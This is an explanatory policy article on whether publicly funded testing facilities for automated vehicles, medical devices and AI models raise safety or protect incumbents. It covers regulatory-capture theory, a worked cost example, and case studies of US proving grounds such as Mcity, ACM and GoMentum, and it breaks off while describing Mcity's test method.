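# Publicly funded testing facilities for vehicles, medical devices and AI: do they raise safety standards or entrench incumbents?

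## What are publicly funded testing facilities, and how could they help safety or protect established firms?

A publicly funded testing facility is a site, laboratory or institute for testing the performance or safety of products, funded wholly or partly by a government. Government crash tests of cars are a familiar example. In recent years governments have begun to fund similar facilities for newer products, including automated vehicles, medical devices that run on software, and advanced AI models.

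Supporters expect these facilities to spread good safety practice through a whole industry, including to firms that could never afford a test track or a specialist laboratory. Sceptics suspect that the main users are large companies, which get cheap testing and what looks like government approval. Economists have given reasons to expect either result.

### Three kinds of facility

A proving ground is a closed track or controlled road network for testing vehicles. A typical one is AstaZero, which belongs to the Swedish state-owned research group RISE. Carmakers and their suppliers test vehicles there at every stage from early concept to finished product. The European Commission's *A European Strategy on Research and Technology Infrastructures* (2025) lists Volvo Cars and Ericsson among AstaZero's partners, along with a broad range of smaller firms. The Commission uses the broader term "technology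 infrastructures" for the equipment and facilities that firms need to develop, test, scale up and validate a technology.

In medicine, a test bed is a laboratory, hospital or simulated setting where a firm tries out a device or health AI product before or during approval. A firm developing a robot for hospital wards, for example, needs to know whether it can work around beds in corridors and hurried nurses, conditions that an engineering laboratory cannot reproduce. The EU part-funds a set of Testing and Experimentation Facilities, including one for health care. *Unlocking innovation*, an article for health managers, describes the services as technical infrastructure, training and advice.

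AI safety institutes are government bodies that evaluate advanced AI models. Britain set up the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It defined evaluation as using a range of techniques to assess what a system can do, with special attention to capabilities that could cause harm. In 2024 UK AISI and its American counterpart each tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). These institutes need access to the model rather than a track or hospital ward. Only the developer can supply an unreleased model, usually under an access agreement (a contract or memorandum that lets the institute test).

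### Testing, approval and sandboxes

A testing facility for medical devices gives a firm data, while a regulator's approval gives it legal permission to sell the device. The firm may include the data in its application, but the hospital that hosted the trial has no say in the regulator's decision.

With AI models the separation goes further, because often there is no approval decision. techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, told its members that UK AISI is not a regulator, does not stamp systems "safe" or "unsafe", and leaves the decision to release with the developer. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to take the results as an indication of whether any system was safe. UK AISI has explained such caution by saying that the field is too young for independent evaluations to work as certification.

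The other related arrangement is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under relaxed rules. Under Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, national authorities supervise AI sandbox trials and can suspend them, permanently if necessary. Participants remain liable for any damage they do to third parties, but they are protected from fines under the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) uses Claudio Novelli and colleagues' division of the process into pre-testing, testing and post-testing, with eligibility decided in the first phase.

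A sandbox may have no testing equipment of its own. Article 58 of the AI Act mentions testing and experimentation facilities as outside bodies that the sandbox should involve. Small firms in a sandbox can expect officials to direct them to these facilities. So a start-up with a diagnostic tool might use a facility to find out whether the tool works and a sandbox to find out what the law requires of it.

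The distinction is less clear in practice. Engels, Wentland and Pfotenhauer point out in *Testing future societies?* (2019) that test beds on real streets often need changes to local law before they can open. Their example is Toronto's waterfront, where the city promised to waive many building, transport and energy regulations for Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google.

### How a facility could raise safety

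If a test rig costs F to build and c per use, n firms that each build a rig and test once spend n(F + c) in total. If they share one rig, they spend F + nc, which saves (n − 1)F. Sharing can also improve safety because more firms test. A firm that expects a test to be worth less than F + c to it will not build a rig, and its product goes untested. If a shared facility charges only c, the same firm will test as long as it expects the benefit to exceed c.

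Lack of money seems to be a more common barrier for small firms. The European Commission's *User Needs for Technology Infrastructures* (2025) reports a survey of 328 enterprises from late 2024, in which 69% of start-ups and firms with up to 250 employees named lack of money as a barrier to using test facilities, against 47% of larger firms. The Commission distributed the questionnaire largely through industry associations and government contacts, and four in five respondents already used such facilities. The survey therefore includes few firms that have never heard of these facilities, some of which may face worse obstacles than price.

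A facility can also develop test methods, which outlast individual test results. Gregory Tassey, an economist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term "infratechnologies" for measurement and test methods, engineering data, quality-control techniques and the technical basis of standards. Tassey (2008), in *Modeling and Measuring the Economic Roles of Technology Infrastructure*, argued that private firms will spend too little on them because the firm that develops a test method bears the whole cost, while its rivals can use the method too. Yet a method is nearly worthless as a standard if only its inventor uses it. Tassey concludes that this spillover, which economists usually treat as a problem because it weakens the incentive to invest, is the whole purpose of infratechnologies.

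His model puts the point in one line:

ΔKEᵢ = ηⱼ · e^(−KNⱼ/REᵢ) · REᵢ^λ

The left side is the new proprietary knowledge that firm i gains. REᵢ is the firm's spending on applied research, KNⱼ is the basic shared technology that industry j needs first, and λ is a scale parameter. Test methods affect ηⱼ, the efficiency of the industry's shared technical infrastructure. Because ηⱼ is the same for every firm in the industry, a better public method raises each firm's yield from research by the same percentage. Tassey was modelling innovation in general, but the model can also apply to knowledge of how a product fails. However, the same percentage increase produces a larger gain for a firm with a bigger research budget, so even a method that anyone can download helps the largest firms most in absolute terms.

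*The Theory and Practice of Public-Sector R&D Economic Impact Analysis* (Link and Scott, 2012) mentions the reference materials that NIST supplies for measuring sulfur in fuel. These materials are an example of an infratechnology. When a refinery and its customer calibrate their instruments against the same sample, they get the same result and have no reason to dispute it. A published procedure, dataset or software tool could serve the same purpose in testing vehicles or AI models.

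Published test results influence buyers. In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, analyses the data and shares it with the public. Because every car undergoes the same test, buyers can compare models, and a manufacturer with a poor result has a commercial reason to improve. Older programmes offer some measurements of how large that effect has been. AI testing currently compares poorly. ABC News (2026), in an Associated Press story titled *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, reported that CAISI, which gets $10 million a year, had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking why since August.

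Finally, a facility can teach the people who write the rules. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government gave this as a main reason for the institute, arguing that governments need their own technical experts and that what those experts learn should inform regulation. This route to safety does not require tested firms to change their behaviour, but it depends on whose products officials see. An official who spends three years testing models from two companies will learn a great deal about those companies' problems but may learn much less about those of other firms.

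### How a facility could protect established firms

The classic source for the sceptical view is the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and chiefly serves the industry's own interests. Stigler asked why the powerful American oil industry had not sought cash instead of a quota on imported oil. By his figures, the quota cost consumers about $5 billion a year, while $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. His answer was that new refiners would have entered the industry to claim a share of the cash. Because new firms can claim part of a subsidy unless something keeps them out, industries with political power prefer controls on entry to cash.

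His evidence for the preference includes the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Free testing is a subsidy in kind, so Stigler's reasoning about cash subsidies also applies to it. Entrants share the benefit if anyone can use the facility, but a facility that chooses its users can exclude them.

There are good reasons not to accept Stigler's theory in full. A commentator in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness and gives its famous sentence as the main example. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now attach it to the article. Stigler's own data also show that the oil scheme favoured small firms. The smallest refiners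 received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily oil input and the largest only 3.8%, since small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators. European sandboxes also favour small firms, which get in free apart from exceptional costs, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches*.

A facility can still favour established firms in several ways, most plainly by choosing whom to invite. Even without any bad motive, an institute with a small staff will test the products that seem most important, and those tend to belong to the biggest firms. One respondent to a European Commission survey complained that some facilities gave preference to large enterprises, though a single complaint proves little. There is stronger evidence that firms can miss out without being refused. The Commission found that companies outside a facility's own region usually do not know what it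 offers. In its survey, 60% of small firms and start-ups said that better information about the services would help them use test facilities more, compared with 5% of larger firms.

Confidential results could also protect established firms, because a tested firm learns where its product fails and its competitors do not. OpenAI, for example, received the testers' initial findings on o1 before release, when such findings are most useful. According to techUK, UK AISI keeps the details of its methods secret to prevent gaming, and publishes selected results without proprietary information or material sensitive for national security. These are reasonable precautions. Many firms in the Commission's survey also named fear of losing industrial secrets as a barrier to using test facilities, so a facility that published everything might have no users.

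A firm that has tested its product at a government facility can also mention this to customers, investors and ministers, few of whom will have read the disclaimer. This implied endorsement costs the government nothing, may be worth more than the test, and doesn't require the test to be demanding. Engels and colleagues studied two German energy projects and found a persistent tension between open-ended experiment and pressure to demonstrate success. Energy projects differ from AI models and pacemakers, but any facility whose funding depends on looking useful will face similar pressure.

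The content of a test can also favor large firms, because they have the staff to sit on technical committees and a test designed around their products will suit them. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, gives the general theory. It models an industry with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors who take the market price as given. The dominant firm can gain from a measure that raises everybody's costs, as long as it raises the fringe's costs enough. The small firms then produce less, the price rises, and the dominant firm collects the higher price on every unit it sells. One example in the paper is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the firm that promotes it. Unlike selling below cost to ruin a competitor, this strategy is profitable immediately and does not require the rival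 to leave the market.

Raising rivals' costs is profitable for a dominant firm if the price rises by more than the firm's own average cost does. Holding the dominant firm's output fixed, the price rise equals the increase in the marginal cost of the fringe (its smaller rivals) divided by 1 + ε/((1 − σ)εₛ), where ε is the elasticity of market demand, εₛ the elasticity of the fringe's supply, and σ the dominant firm's market share. If ε = 1, εₛ = 2 and σ = 0.6, the divisor is 2.25, and a testing rule that adds $9 to the fringe's marginal cost raises the price by $4. The dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than $4 to its own average cost. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) lists lobbying legislatures or agencies for rules that disadvantage rivals as one method.

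Stigler had found a similar pattern on American roads. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, partly to protect highways. Railways, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, also stood to gain from the limits. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where rail hauls were longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheelers.

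Salop and Scheffman's model mostly concerns costs that grow with each unit sold, whereas a firm pays for a safety test once. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional literature concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost affects whether a firm enters the market at all, and that decision depends on how many units the firm can spread the cost over.

### A worked example

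In a hypothetical market, a safety test costs $1 million per product, and firms must pass it before anyone will buy from them. An incumbent, meaning an established firm, sells 10 million units, while an entrant sells 50,000.

| Arrangement | Incumbent's test cost per unit | Entrant's test cost per unit | Gap | Public bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm pays for its own test | $0.10 | $20 | $19.90 | $0 |
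| Free testing, open to all | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2 million |
| Free testing for the incumbent only | $0 | $20 | $20 | $1 million |

The incumbent receives the same $1 million subsidy in the second and third rows, worth ten cents a unit, but access to the subsidy is worth $20 a unit to the entrant. If the entrant earns $15 on each sale before paying for the test, it loses $250,000 under private testing or the closed scheme and makes $750,000 under the open one. The closed scheme costs half as much as the open one, so it will look better to a treasury that considers only its own spending.

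It is also unclear whether open testing benefits the incumbent. It saves the company $1 million, but if the entrant's arrival forces the company to cut its price by more than ten cents, it loses more than it saves, even before counting customers who switch. A company can therefore sincerely welcome a government facility and still want access to it restricted, which is a small-scale example of Stigler's point about cash and quotas.

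Comparing the first row with the third, however, weakens the sceptics' case. The closed facility widens the cost gap by only ten cents, so the entrant is hardly worse off than with no facility. A closed scheme would do serious harm on cost only if something else changed, most likely the requirement itself. Suppose that before the facility opened nobody expected the test, so neither firm paid for it. The government then tests the incumbent's product for free, buyers and insurers come to expect a test, and the entrant must find an extra $20 a unit. A safety norm (a test or practice that firms follow because their industry, buyers or regulators expect it) has spread, as the supporters hoped, but it has also put the entrant out of business.

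Publication can reduce the entrant's disadvantage. Suppose the facility still admits only the incumbent but publishes its test method in full. The entrant no longer has to design its own test and can run the published one in its own workshop for $50,000, so its testing cost falls from $20 a unit to $1. These figures are invented, but the example shows why what a facility publishes can matter as much as which firms it admits.

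### Four questions, and the trouble with answering them

Four questions help in judging a facility. The first is who gets in. A published application procedure with stated criteria is different from access arranged by phone, and the list of actual users is better evidence than the eligibility rules. The second is who pays, and for how much of the test. A facility that charges everyone full cost leaves the first row of the table unchanged. The third is what the facility publishes: methods, results for named products, summaries, or nothing. The fourth is whether safety also improves among firms that never used the facility. This spillover is the hardest to observe, and the case for public money depends on it most, since a large firm that wanted to test its own product could have paid for the test.

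A measure can raise safety and also protect established firms. The economist Sam Peltzman gives two American examples in a review of Stigler's legacy, summarised in the Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Requiring proof that a drug is safe and effective may well benefit patients on balance, but large established companies can bear the expense far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the industry. Salop and Scheffman reach a compatible conclusion from theory. A measure that raises costs and prices without increasing demand makes society poorer. If it also makes buyers value the product more, as a credible safety test might, that gain has to be weighed against the higher price, and society may end up better or worse off. In the invented example, the large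 benefit of ten million safer units a year has to be weighed against the loss of 50,000 unsold units and of whatever the entrant might have become.

Doing that weighing for a real facility requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Tassey says evaluators rarely have one. Ideally they would compare an industry's costs before and after the government stepped in, but in most technology industries it is hard to collect accurate records from more than about six years back, and managers in some industries put the limit for certain data at three years. So evaluators ask people in the industry what extra costs they would have had without the government project.

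Link and Scott reviewed seventeen impact studies of NIST's work, most of which drew their benefit figures from interviews or surveys. The studies largely counted costs that firms had avoided in research, production and sales, which is not a measure of injuries avoided. Link and Scott regard the totals as conservative because the studies left out many benefits that were too hard to quantify. That is reasonable for benefits, but the respondents work at existing firms that used the technology, so the totals leave out harm to entrants that gave up because they had no suitable test.

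Simply comparing tested products with untested ones is also unreliable, because careful firms are more likely to volunteer for a test and their products would probably have been safer anyway. To isolate the facility's effect, a researcher needs some products that missed out for reasons unrelated to their quality, for instance because a programme began with one class of vehicle and reached the others years later. A few older programmes expanded in roughly that way. But the new facilities for automated vehicles, medical AI and AI models mostly accept firms that apply or are invited, and there are few records of how those firms tested their products beforehand.

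## Who uses publicly funded proving grounds for automated vehicles, and what do they share?

The US federal government once tried to get proving grounds to share what they learned about testing automated vehicles, whose software does some or all of the driving. It gave the sites an official title but no money, and withdrew the title less than two years later. States, universities and companies paid for the tracks, and most of what their clients learn there stays private.

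### The ten designated sites

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Solicitation of Proposals for Designation of Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds Pilot* (2016) invited test tracks, race tracks, cities, highway corridors and campuses to apply. Each applicant had to appoint a safety officer, who would meet the other sites' officers every quarter, and commit to sharing its approach to safety and the safety data from its testing. The chosen sites would form a "Community of Practice". In a statement in Insurance Journal's *10 U.S.-Designated Autonomous Vehicle Testing Sites*, Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx promised that this would help both the participants and the general public learn faster.

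The data commitment covered only data that was neither proprietary nor confidential, and the notice contained no rule for deciding which data that was. A site could meet a separate criterion, on readiness, by showing either that several users could test there or that it shared its data openly with the public.

Applicants had twenty days from publication to submit up to fifteen pages. More than 60 applied, according to *Key Trends and Partnerships in USDOT AV Proving Grounds* (2017), which the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, wrote within a week of the announcement. Foxx named ten proving grounds on 19 January 2017, his last full day in office. They included a US Army test centre in Maryland, a toll road in North Carolina, express lanes and city streets around San Diego, and a partnership of Texas universities. Eno listed Uber and the parts maker Delphi as known partners or testers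 in Pittsburgh. It listed Honda, the self-driving truck company Otto and the shuttle maker EasyMile among the partners of GoMentum Station in California. The University of Wisconsin was still in talks with companies.

The applications are public, though not always complete. Penn State's *Application for Designation of Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds* (2016) has a notice on its cover that it contains confidential business information, which the rules allowed. The fullest account of what a site was willing to promise is in the application from the American Center for Mobility (ACM), a non-profit track then under development near Detroit. The department posted that application online in 2020.

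ACM committed to sharing safety approaches, information and data, and to publishing non-confidential results through conferences, papers and regular technical briefs. It also proposed a common protocol for reporting safety incidents during testing. But it doubted that any manufacturer would share all its vehicle and incident data, so it planned to have a group of users agree on a smaller set of "noteworthy scenarios" to share. When a government agency commissioned a test, ACM would give the agency whatever data it required, subject to privacy. Other users had "the option to share all or portions of their data".

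Voluntary disclosure left the decision to clients, and a company whose car has failed to detect a pedestrian has little reason to report it. Sharing scenarios was more promising, because a scenario describes the situation and not the software. If a car fails when a cyclist emerges from behind a parked van at dusk, a rival can stage the same event on its own track without learning how the first car works.

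### Why the department withdrew the title

The U.S. Department of Transportation ended the designations in *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, guidance better known as AV 3.0. It released the guidance on 4 October 2018, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Automated Vehicles 3.0* (2018). By then Elaine Chao had replaced Foxx. The department reasoned that testing had spread so quickly, with so much private investment, that government had no need to favour particular locations or "pick winners and losers". It promised that any future support would follow neutral, objective criteria and be open to every state where relevant testing was under way.

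Federal designation plainly had some value to the sites that held it. In testimony to Congress in September 2018, the Contra Costa Transportation Authority (2018), the Californian public body behind GoMentum, introduced the site as one of the ten federally designated proving grounds. The selection was hurried, with one month between the deadline and the announcement. Officials had also reserved the right to consider geographical balance as well as merit.

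Concern about favouritism was a weak reason for ending the whole scheme, though. The department said it had never directed any federal benefit to the ten sites because of their designation, so the rejected applicants had missed out only on a label. Foxx's notice had also allowed for more designations every year. Chao could have offered the title to any site that met the published criteria, which would have dealt with the favouritism and kept the commitment to share. Picking locations was also not unusual for the department, whose aviation agency had designated six drone test sites.

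The passage that withdrew the designations mentions neither the Community of Practice nor anything it had published. The group had little time, though, and ACM's own track opened only in December 2017. Transportation for America, an advocacy group, objected in *Ten things to know about USDOT's new framework to guide the future* (2018) that AV 3.0 as a whole left private companies in control of data and free to operate mostly in secret.

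The Contra Costa Transportation Authority, one of the ten, soon afterwards won $7.5 million through a competitive federal programme to run three pilot projects with automated vehicles. In its application, it promised to share usable data with the department for use in writing rules. A Federal Transit Administration fact sheet (FTA, 2021) set out where the projects would store their reports and vehicle data. The application and its data plan were much more specific than anything the ten sites had to sign in 2016, and the department was offering money in return.

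### Mcity: members pay, and members steer

Mcity, a mock town at the University of Michigan, opened in July 2015. It was not one of the ten, although the university was a founding partner of ACM. METRO Magazine put its cost at about $10 million, shared by the university and the state transport department. According to The Truth About Cars' *Michigan to Stay Ahead of Silicon Valley With "Mcity"* (2015), the state contributed $3 million, and companies were expected to cover the running costs for at least the first three years.

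Fifteen companies joined a "Leadership Circle" at $1 million each over three years, and 33 affiliates paid $150,000 each. Their fees totalled roughly $20 million, twice what the track had cost to build. WardsAuto, a trade publication, called the price of entry steep and listed Ford, GM, Honda, Toyota, Nissan, Bosch, Qualcomm and the insurer State Farm among the Leadership Circle's members. Any organisation could use the track, but the centre's partners and the university's staff and students had priority.

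The money also bought influence over the research. When eleven firms committed another $11 million in 2017, a State Farm research director said in Vehicle Service Pros' *University of Michigan's 'Mock city' serves as real-life proving ground* that membership gave the insurer early access to data and findings, and a chance to encourage the research most useful to its business. Mcity's *For Industry*, the current offer to companies, still gives members priority use at reduced rates and a part in steering strategy for applied research.

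Mcity charges small firms less. Its membership fees now depend on a company's revenue, and according to its *How to schedule time on the test track*, start-ups and government agencies can book track time at members' rates. New users must sign the track agreement and show proof of liability insurance. In November 2022, affiliate members paid $4,690 a day for the whole track, plus $106 an hour for a technician to do custom installation (Mcity, 2022). A start-up with some investment could afford that, but a firm that pays by the day has no obvious say in what the centre studies.

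Besides renting out its track, Mcity lets researchers across the country run remote tests that combine the real track with simulated traffic, and its staff have published methods for judging automated vehicles. As part of a research university, it has reasons to publish that a track dependent on rental income lacks.

### The American Center for Mobility: public land, private tests

ACM occupies about 500 acres at Willow Run, once the site of a wartime bomber factory. In its 2016 application it claimed $130 million of "direct or incorporated investment". It itemised this as $37.5 million from the State of Michigan, $4 million from private funders, and $88 million for the roads, bridges and other structures already on or beside the land. Private money therefore initially made up about 3% of the total and nearly a tenth of the new cash.

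Michigan continued to fund the American Center for Mobility (ACM). The grants reported in Gardner Business Media's *Michigan Approves More Funding for Autonomous Vehicle Test Center* total $50 million, at a time when ACM expected to spend $80 million. More companies then joined. AT&T, Toyota, Ford, Hyundai and the parts maker Visteon became founder-level sponsors, and the last four gave $5 million each. Those four contributions and $2 million from Subaru, announced in Area Development's *Subaru Invests $2 Million in Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, American Center for Mobility* (2018), made up a fifth of the $110 million that ACM had secured by the beginning of 2018. The first two users, Visteon and Toyota's research arm, both came from the list of sponsors.

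Besides getting track time as a sponsor, Hyundai joined a team of government and industry representatives at ACM that was developing standards and regulations for automated vehicles, according to Gardner Business Media's *Hyundai Joins Advanced Mobility Test Center in Michigan*. ACM had signed an agreement with SAE International, the engineers' body that writes many of the car industry's technical standards, to speed up such work. ACM said that forty organisations, including Ford, GM, Toyota, Delphi and Bosch, had sent it letters of support, and that many of them had helped to design the track around their requirements.

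This is the closest the record of these sites comes to what the sceptics fear. A start-up can rent the same road as Toyota at a fair price and still find that the road, and perhaps the standards that result from work there, suit Toyota's vehicles better. But this is only an opportunity for influence. A large carmaker knows useful things about what a test track needs, and these accounts contain no evidence that a sponsor used its seat to keep a rival out.

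The market did not develop as ACM's founders had expected. Gardner Business Media reported that the centre was looking for tenants and more use of its track two years after opening. Reuben Sarkar, who ran the centre from 2020, told Concentrate's *American Center for Mobility marks 10 years of evolution and innovation* that driverless cars had proved much harder to build cost-effectively than people had thought. From 2022 the centre turned towards cybersecurity and sustainability. Its publicly named users now include Snowbotix, whose robots clear snow and mow grass on the campus, and Motmot, which makes underwater robots for inspecting infrastructure. Snowbotix does maintenance for ACM and gets a place to try out new features, an arrangement its founder said had sped up development "far beyond what would be possible on our own".

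ACM had served more than 200 customers by the spring of 2026 and logged 5,596 hours of testing in 2025, according to Ann Arbor SPARK's *At 10 Years Old, American Center for Mobility Is a Proving Ground* (2026), a promotional article by a development agency that helped found the centre. The article also says that the identities and programmes of most customers were confidential. Neither figure distinguishes large firms from small ones, or automated cars from chargers and lawnmowers. The share of small firms among ACM's users, which would help show who benefits from Michigan's money, is therefore unknown outside the centre.

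The American Center for Mobility (ACM, 2026) reviewed its past ten years in April, when it announced that Sarkar was leaving to run SAE International. It described its testing as "largely confidential". It counted track hours, visitors, events, office space let, $3 million in state and local taxes and similar payments, and $100 million in "matching funds" since opening. The matching funds combine corporate contributions, customers' fees and federal research grants, so the total does not show how much came from industry. ACM listed nothing on safety, such as hazards found, scenarios shared or test methods passed on, although ten years earlier it had promised to share all of these, or at least to try.

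These proving grounds sell confidentiality as part of their service. A firm that tests a car years before launch may reveal its plans just by turning up, so ACM said in its application that clients could book the entire facility for highly sensitive work. It now advertises a "confidential, controlled, and flexible environment".

### Paying small firms to test

Michigan also helps entrants by subsidising the firm instead of the track. In a presentation for applicants, the Michigan Office of Future Mobility and Electrification (2026) offered grants for testing at approved sites, including Mcity and ACM. Awards can range from $50,000 to $500,000 and are typically between $50,000 and $150,000. A grant of $100,000 would have bought about 21 days on the whole Mcity track at the affiliates' 2022 rate. One earlier recipient, Mapless AI, used Mcity to test its system for driving cars remotely.

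This process is more open than sponsorship. A firm fills in a standard application, at least ten outside experts from industry score it in published categories, and officials from several state agencies make the final choice. The lead applicant must be a technology company, not a test site or a university, and needs at least one partner based in Michigan, which can be the test site. Matching money from industry earns only five points out of 100, so a firm with little money but a good project has a decent chance.

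The scheme is an economic development programme, and the state judges it as one. Grant recipients report every quarter on spending and on indicators such as businesses served, jobs, new partnerships and investment raised. Neither these examples nor the scoring categories include safety, although the office can add indicators of its own. The scheme should lower the cost of testing for small firms, as supporters of public facilities hope, but it is not set up to find out whether vehicles become safer.

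### GoMentum: from public body to motoring club

GoMentum Station, in Concord, California, covers about 5,000 acres. The Contra Costa Transportation Authority and its partners founded it to give companies space to test in exchange for giving the public sector an early look at the technology. The authority announced in October 2017 that Toyota's research institute had signed up to test hazardous driving scenarios there.

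The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, then announced an exclusive partnership with Gomentum Station. The Contra Costa Transportation Authority's *AAA and Gomentum Station announce exclusive partnership agreement* describes the deal as giving AAA "a seat at the table" and cites a survey in which three-quarters of US drivers were sceptical of riding in a self-driving car. Craig's (2019) *AAA acquires largest autonomous vehicle test site in the USA* reports that AAA's regional club for Northern California, Nevada and Utah bought the facility in January 2019. The price was undisclosed, and the authority remained heavily involved. AAA was still managing the site in September 2022, when the transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, visited.

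A motoring club is an unusual owner for a proving ground. It does not make cars, so it has less reason than a carmaker to bias the tests, and its members have an interest in safety. But a public authority in California has to answer requests for its records and a private club generally does not, so the public lost access to some information, such as the undisclosed price.

Large developers can also own their test tracks. Waymo, the sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis, bought a 5,500-acre proving ground in Arizona from an Apple holding company for $220 million, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. That is 22 times what Mcity cost to build. It is hard to argue that public tracks keep a company like Waymo ahead. If anything, access to Mcity at $4,690 a day matters most to firms that could not afford a $220 million track.

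### What governments elsewhere ask for

Other governments have taken a larger part in organising testing. Britain has CAM Testbed UK, a network of test sites that Zenzic coordinates; South Korea has a mock town called K-City; and China has national pilot zones. A government that organises testing can in principle also set the terms on data, but governments have used that power very differently.

The clearest comparison, by Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues in *Mutual Benefit* (2024), covers tests on public roads in four jurisdictions. Singapore first confined test vehicles to lightly used roads full of government sensors, and later to a fixed area. Every vehicle had to carry a recorder that stored data in a format approved by the transport ministry, including whether the human or the system was driving when something went wrong. The government's own sensors along the route gave it some chance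 of noticing if a company left something out.

Sweden let applicants define what counted as safe enough. Companies had to report incidents, but they had a year to do it and chose which data were relevant.

California requires companies to report collisions and "disengagements" each year. A disengagement occurs when the automated mode switches off because it has failed or because the test driver must take over for safety. The reports are public, but many are useless. Goedicke and colleagues quote a description that recurs in Waymo's reports: "unwanted movement of the vehicle that was undesirable under the circumstances". Massachusetts asks companies to share non-proprietary information with a state working group, and some of those reports did list specific difficulties, such as fog or cyclists crossing lane markings. Goedicke and colleagues suspect that publicity is part of California's problem,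 because companies have good reason to be vague when anyone can read their reports. They thought companies might report more frankly to a smaller audience.

### The case for compulsory sharing

Goedicke and colleagues want the law to require companies that test on public roads to share safety data. Drawing on medical ethics, they argue that testing an unproven vehicle in traffic is an experiment on everyone it passes, including pedestrians, who never agreed to take part as passengers did. They apply the three principles of the Belmont Report, the basis of American rules on research with human subjects.

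The principle of respect for persons normally requires informed consent. Nobody can get consent from a whole city, but emergency medicine has the same problem with unconscious patients, and American rules allow research on them if the researchers consult the community and publish the results. On this view a city can consent on its residents' behalf, but only if it knows what is going on. The principle of beneficence requires researchers to keep risks as low as they can. If one company discovers that its cars misread a certain kind of junction and doesn't tell its competitors, they will have to discover the problem themselves, at the same risk to passers-by. Makers of medical devices already have to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to a database that their rivals can read. The principle of justice requires a fair division of risks and benefits, but at present companies keep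 what they learn from tests that put the public at risk.

How much companies disclose would depend on what happened. In ordinary driving, they would share basic information about vehicle behaviour and road conditions in near real time. After a disengagement, they would share enough detail for another company to reconstruct the situation and run its own software through it. After a collision, they would share as much as possible within one or two weeks. A neutral third party would hold the data and decide who could see what. This arrangement would follow an American aviation scheme in which MITRE, a non-profit organisation, collects and shares the industry's safety data.

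Companies have a serious objection to sharing test data, and Goedicke and colleagues concede part of it, writing that sharing "admittedly trades away some competitive advantage". Test data is expensive. A firm that has driven ten million miles would give its rivals far more than it got back, and it would have less reason to seek new discoveries if every one went straight to competitors. Tassey described the same problem with test methods.

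In the United States, a rule requiring companies to share test data could also face a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that trade secrets can count as property, and the government must pay compensation when it takes property for public use. Courts usually weigh the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Goedicke and colleagues conclude that all three factors favor the government. They argue that companies could still use the data, that anyone entering such a heavily regulated industry should have expected reporting rules, and that the rule would apply to every tester and exist to prevent harm.

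The paper's argument is weakest on economic harm. It calls the data "peripheral" on the grounds that they reveal nothing about a company's algorithms, but it opens by describing test data as an essential competitive element for the companies concerned. Both can be partly true, since a description of a dangerous junction is worth much less than the complete sensor record of a million junctions. The paper's case is stronger for such descriptions than for raw sensor data. For the rarer and more dangerous events, a scenario that others can rerun would give most of the safety benefit with far less commercial harm. ACM proposed much the same thing in 2016, on a voluntary basis.

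A compulsory sharing rule would mostly benefit entrants, since they have driven the fewest miles and have the most to learn from other firms' driving. Compliance would cost a small firm more per mile, but a standard file format would limit the extra cost. Confidentiality benefits the firms with the most private driving experience.

None of this carries over easily to proving grounds. A closed track has no passers-by whose consent is needed, so a demand for disclosure would have to rest on the public money in the site. That demand would also affect the wrong firms. If Michigan made clients publish what they learned at ACM, a company with $220 million to spend could test on its own land and disclose nothing, while a start-up that needed the public track would have to reveal its failures. Goedicke and colleagues' rule avoids that problem, because even Waymo has to test on public roads eventually.

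## Have proving grounds changed how automated vehicles are judged safe?

Researchers at public proving grounds have developed detailed ways to judge how well an automated vehicle drives, but few regulators use them. Singapore is the clearest exception, requiring every automated vehicle to pass a test at a publicly funded track before going on the road. American regulators rely mainly on road mileage and crash reports, and new United Nations rules rely mainly on audits of each manufacturer's own safety work.

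Test methods can spread even when results stay private. The University of Michigan's Mcity keeps its clients' work confidential but has published its test method in enough detail for others to copy.

### What the Mcity driving test measures

The Mcity Safety Assessment Program has two parts. The Behavioral Competency Test, first called the Driver's License Test, resembles a human driving test and consists of known situations, such as a car cutting in. The Driving Intelligence Test surrounds the vehicle with simulated traffic and estimates how often it would crash.

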